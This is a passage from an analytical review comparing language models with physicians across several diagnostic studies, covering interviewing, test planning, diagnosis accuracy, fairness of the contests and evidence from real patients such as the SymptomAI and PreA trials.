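Nkansah and colleagues tested newer models than the other four studies. Each physician and each system interviewed a simulated patient in Polish, then wrote a diagnosis, a list of alternatives, a plan for tests and a treatment. Other physicians rated the plans from "excellent" to "very poor" against a clinician-written reference, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the results. Doctorina, in the first row, is a commercial system built on OpenAI models.

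| | Expected diagnosis | Expected or accepted alternative diagnosis | Test plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 |

Raters judged 20.7% of the physicians' test plans poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Claude Opus 5's. However, the raters could see whether a plan came from a physician or an AI system. Different reviewers rated the four general-purpose models more than two months after the physicians' session. Several of the researchers work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, apparently the company behind Doctorina.

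The scores also measure only the written plan. Neither the doctors nor the models received results from the tests they proposed, so a long list of tests added no expense and produced no misleading results.

In ClinDiag, where test results did come back, physicians were better than ClinDiag-GPT at both recommending tests and interpreting the results. They failed to recommend a key test in 20.6% of consultations, compared with 31.7% for the model, and they misinterpreted results less often (28.9% against 38.3%). The model conducted only 60 consultations, so chance could account for an 11-point difference, but it did worse on both measures. Physicians who worked with ClinDiag-GPT missed a key test in 20.0% of consultations, about as often as those who worked alone.

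The model also outperforms physicians on ScanBench, where Baichuan-M3 scored 72.1. SDBench measures only the cost of the tests. Its physicians spent just under $3,000 per case, close to GPT-4o's $2,745. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed more than twice as many cases for about the same money, so the physicians probably didn't do worse because they ordered too little testing. They may have ordered the wrong tests or misread the results, and a score based on cost can't distinguish the two.

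### Diagnosis

SDBench has the largest gap of the five studies, with o3 reaching 78.6% and the physicians about 20%. Its journal cases are so difficult that a generalist would normally refer the patient to a specialist.

The gap was smaller on the ordinary Polish cases, which were chosen to reflect how often each disease appears in the national health service's data. Physicians named the expected diagnosis in 57.0% of cases, about 10 to 22 percentage points less than the four general-purpose models. When accepted alternatives also counted, physicians scored 85.0%, more than GPT-5.6-sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. So in 28% of cases, physicians gave an answer that the case writers considered reasonable but not the best. The models may be better at ranking likely diseases. They may also be better at recognising the textbook pattern a case writer had in mind, which would help less with real patients.

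The physicians also differed a great deal, with Doctorina's lead over individual doctors ranging from 6.7 to 46.7 points. The lead averaged 25.0 points, and Nkansah and colleagues give a confidence interval of 17.7 to 32.7. They calculated it by resampling the cases but not the eight doctors, so the average lead over eight other doctors could fall outside that range.

Baichuan-M3 also scored highest on ScanBench's final stage, with 74.4. The study by Hager and colleagues is still the clear case of physicians diagnosing better than models, but the models it tested are three years old, and the physicians only had to interpret findings that someone else had collected.

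### Are the contests fair?

The eight Polish doctors had about six hours for 30 consultations, or 12 minutes each, to type their questions, read the replies and write out the diagnosis and both plans. The simulated patient was also instructed to answer only the first one or two questions if a message contained several unrelated ones. A doctor in a hurry is likely to send several questions at once, while a model loses nothing by asking them one by one.

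Physicians may therefore have scored lower on test plans partly because they had limited time to write. The time limit is less likely to explain a wrong diagnosis, which takes only a few words to write, unless the doctor also cut the interview short.

In all five studies, physicians worked from text, so they could not notice pallor, a limp or a smell of alcohol as they would when meeting a patient. This may have affected the results in ClinDiag, where physical examination was the only main step in which physicians working alone made more errors than the model (25.6% against 20.0%). Most of these errors concerned examinations specific to the patient's problem, such as looking at the skin. The difference of under six points could also be due to chance.

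The SDBench physicians could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and the Polish doctors had only the conversation to work from. In practice, doctors look things up, especially when a case is unusual. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which compared 42 orthopaedic physicians with four models on 40 cases, lists its ban on reference materials as a limitation.

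Access to references might not close the gap, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine had an hour for up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. But the cases already included the findings, so the trial doesn't show whether references would help physicians ask better questions.

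**Cases outside the doctor's specialty.** Models can answer questions well beyond any one doctor's specialty. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts kept an advantage within their own fields, while models did better across a wide range of specialties. Nkansah and colleagues cite a review of 83 studies that similarly found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but found that AI did worse than expert physicians. The review rated 76% of the studies as at high risk of bias, and many must have used models that are now old.

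SDBench's comparison with generalists is realistic for a patient who can only see a generalist, but it is weak evidence of how a model compares with the specialist who would eventually treat the patient. The Polish study is fairer here because its doctors, who worked in family and internal medicine, were seeing primary care cases.

**A marking scheme written for models.** ScanBench's physicians would probably have done better with the same practice on its long checklists that Baichuan-M3 had.

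These problems mostly disadvantage the physicians, although the physicians benefit as much as the models from a simulated patient that is easier to interview than many real ones.

### Evidence from real patients

The largest study with real symptoms is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which Google ran in its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a Gemini chatbot. The basic version had no instruction to interview users, so they decided what to mention. Two versions asked standard questions from medical training, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions but had to ask several before giving a final list of possible conditions.

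All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. An answer counted as accurate if its list of five conditions included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The versions that asked standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

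Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, this is better evidence that questioning improves diagnosis than AI Hospital's regression, where better models also asked better questions. In the earlier experiment, people consulting chatbots left out important symptoms. A chatbot that leads the conversation can recover some of what users don't volunteer.

SymptomAI's comparison with clinicians is narrower. For each of 517 conversations, two clinicians read the transcript and wrote their own lists of possible conditions. A third clinician ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put the AI's first in more than half of cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The AI's list was also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. For every ten cases that only the clinician got right, the AI alone got about 26 right.

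The clinicians could not ask the patient anything, so the study has no physician score for questioning. They also had to diagnose from an interview that someone else had led, which isn't how doctors normally work. The AI did better than the clinicians when they were neutral about or unsure of their own answer, and about equally well when they were confident. An unsure doctor would usually ask another question or examine the patient, but the study design prevented both.

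The answer key also depends on what users remembered and chose to report. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis from a provider. They were similar to the whole group in age, gender and weight, but people with minor illnesses may never have seen a doctor.

A randomised trial in clinics comes closer to routine care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA talked to patients before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes on these patients did not differ significantly from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot in any of the five areas compared, which included history taking, diagnosis and test ordering. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing.

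The researchers take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's conclusions. It also means the chatbot's interview made no detectable difference to the history the doctors recorded or the tests they ordered. The trial measures PreA's effect on doctors, so it can't show whether PreA takes a better or worse history than they do. That would require a model and a physician to interview the same real patients separately, which neither PreA's trial nor SymptomAI did.

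### Does the gap differ by stage?

The evidence that models do better than physicians is strongest for interpreting information that is already available. SymptomAI found this using real symptoms and blinded raters, and the GPT-4 trial found it in a comparison with physicians who could use references. For questioning, the evidence that models do better comes from one contest, run by the winning model's developer, and the older model in ClinDiag did about as well as physicians. For choosing tests, reviewers preferred the newest models' plans, but physicians did better in ClinDiag, the contest that counted missed tests.

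The gap between models and physicians can't be compared in points across stages, because the stages use different scales. In the Polish study, the four general-purpose models led the physicians by an average of 15.5 points on diagnosis and 15.4 on test plans. The similarity means little, because the diagnosis score is the share of cases with the expected answer, while the test plan score is an average rating in which a "good" plan counts as 75.

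ClinDiag reports errors at every stage as a share of consultations, which makes the stages somewhat easier to compare. ClinDiag-GPT's error rate was 3 percentage points higher than physicians' in history taking and 12 points higher in both testing and diagnostic reasoning. The newer models' good results on diagnosis suggest that this weakness in the later stages has changed, but none of the newer studies repeats ClinDiag's count of errors.

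Doing well at one stage also predicts little about the next, even within a single case. Across the six groups in the Polish study, the rank correlation between naming the expected diagnosis and the test plan's rating ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the expected diagnosis, but its test or treatment plan was rated below "good". In another 14, it missed the diagnosis, but both plans were rated good or excellent.
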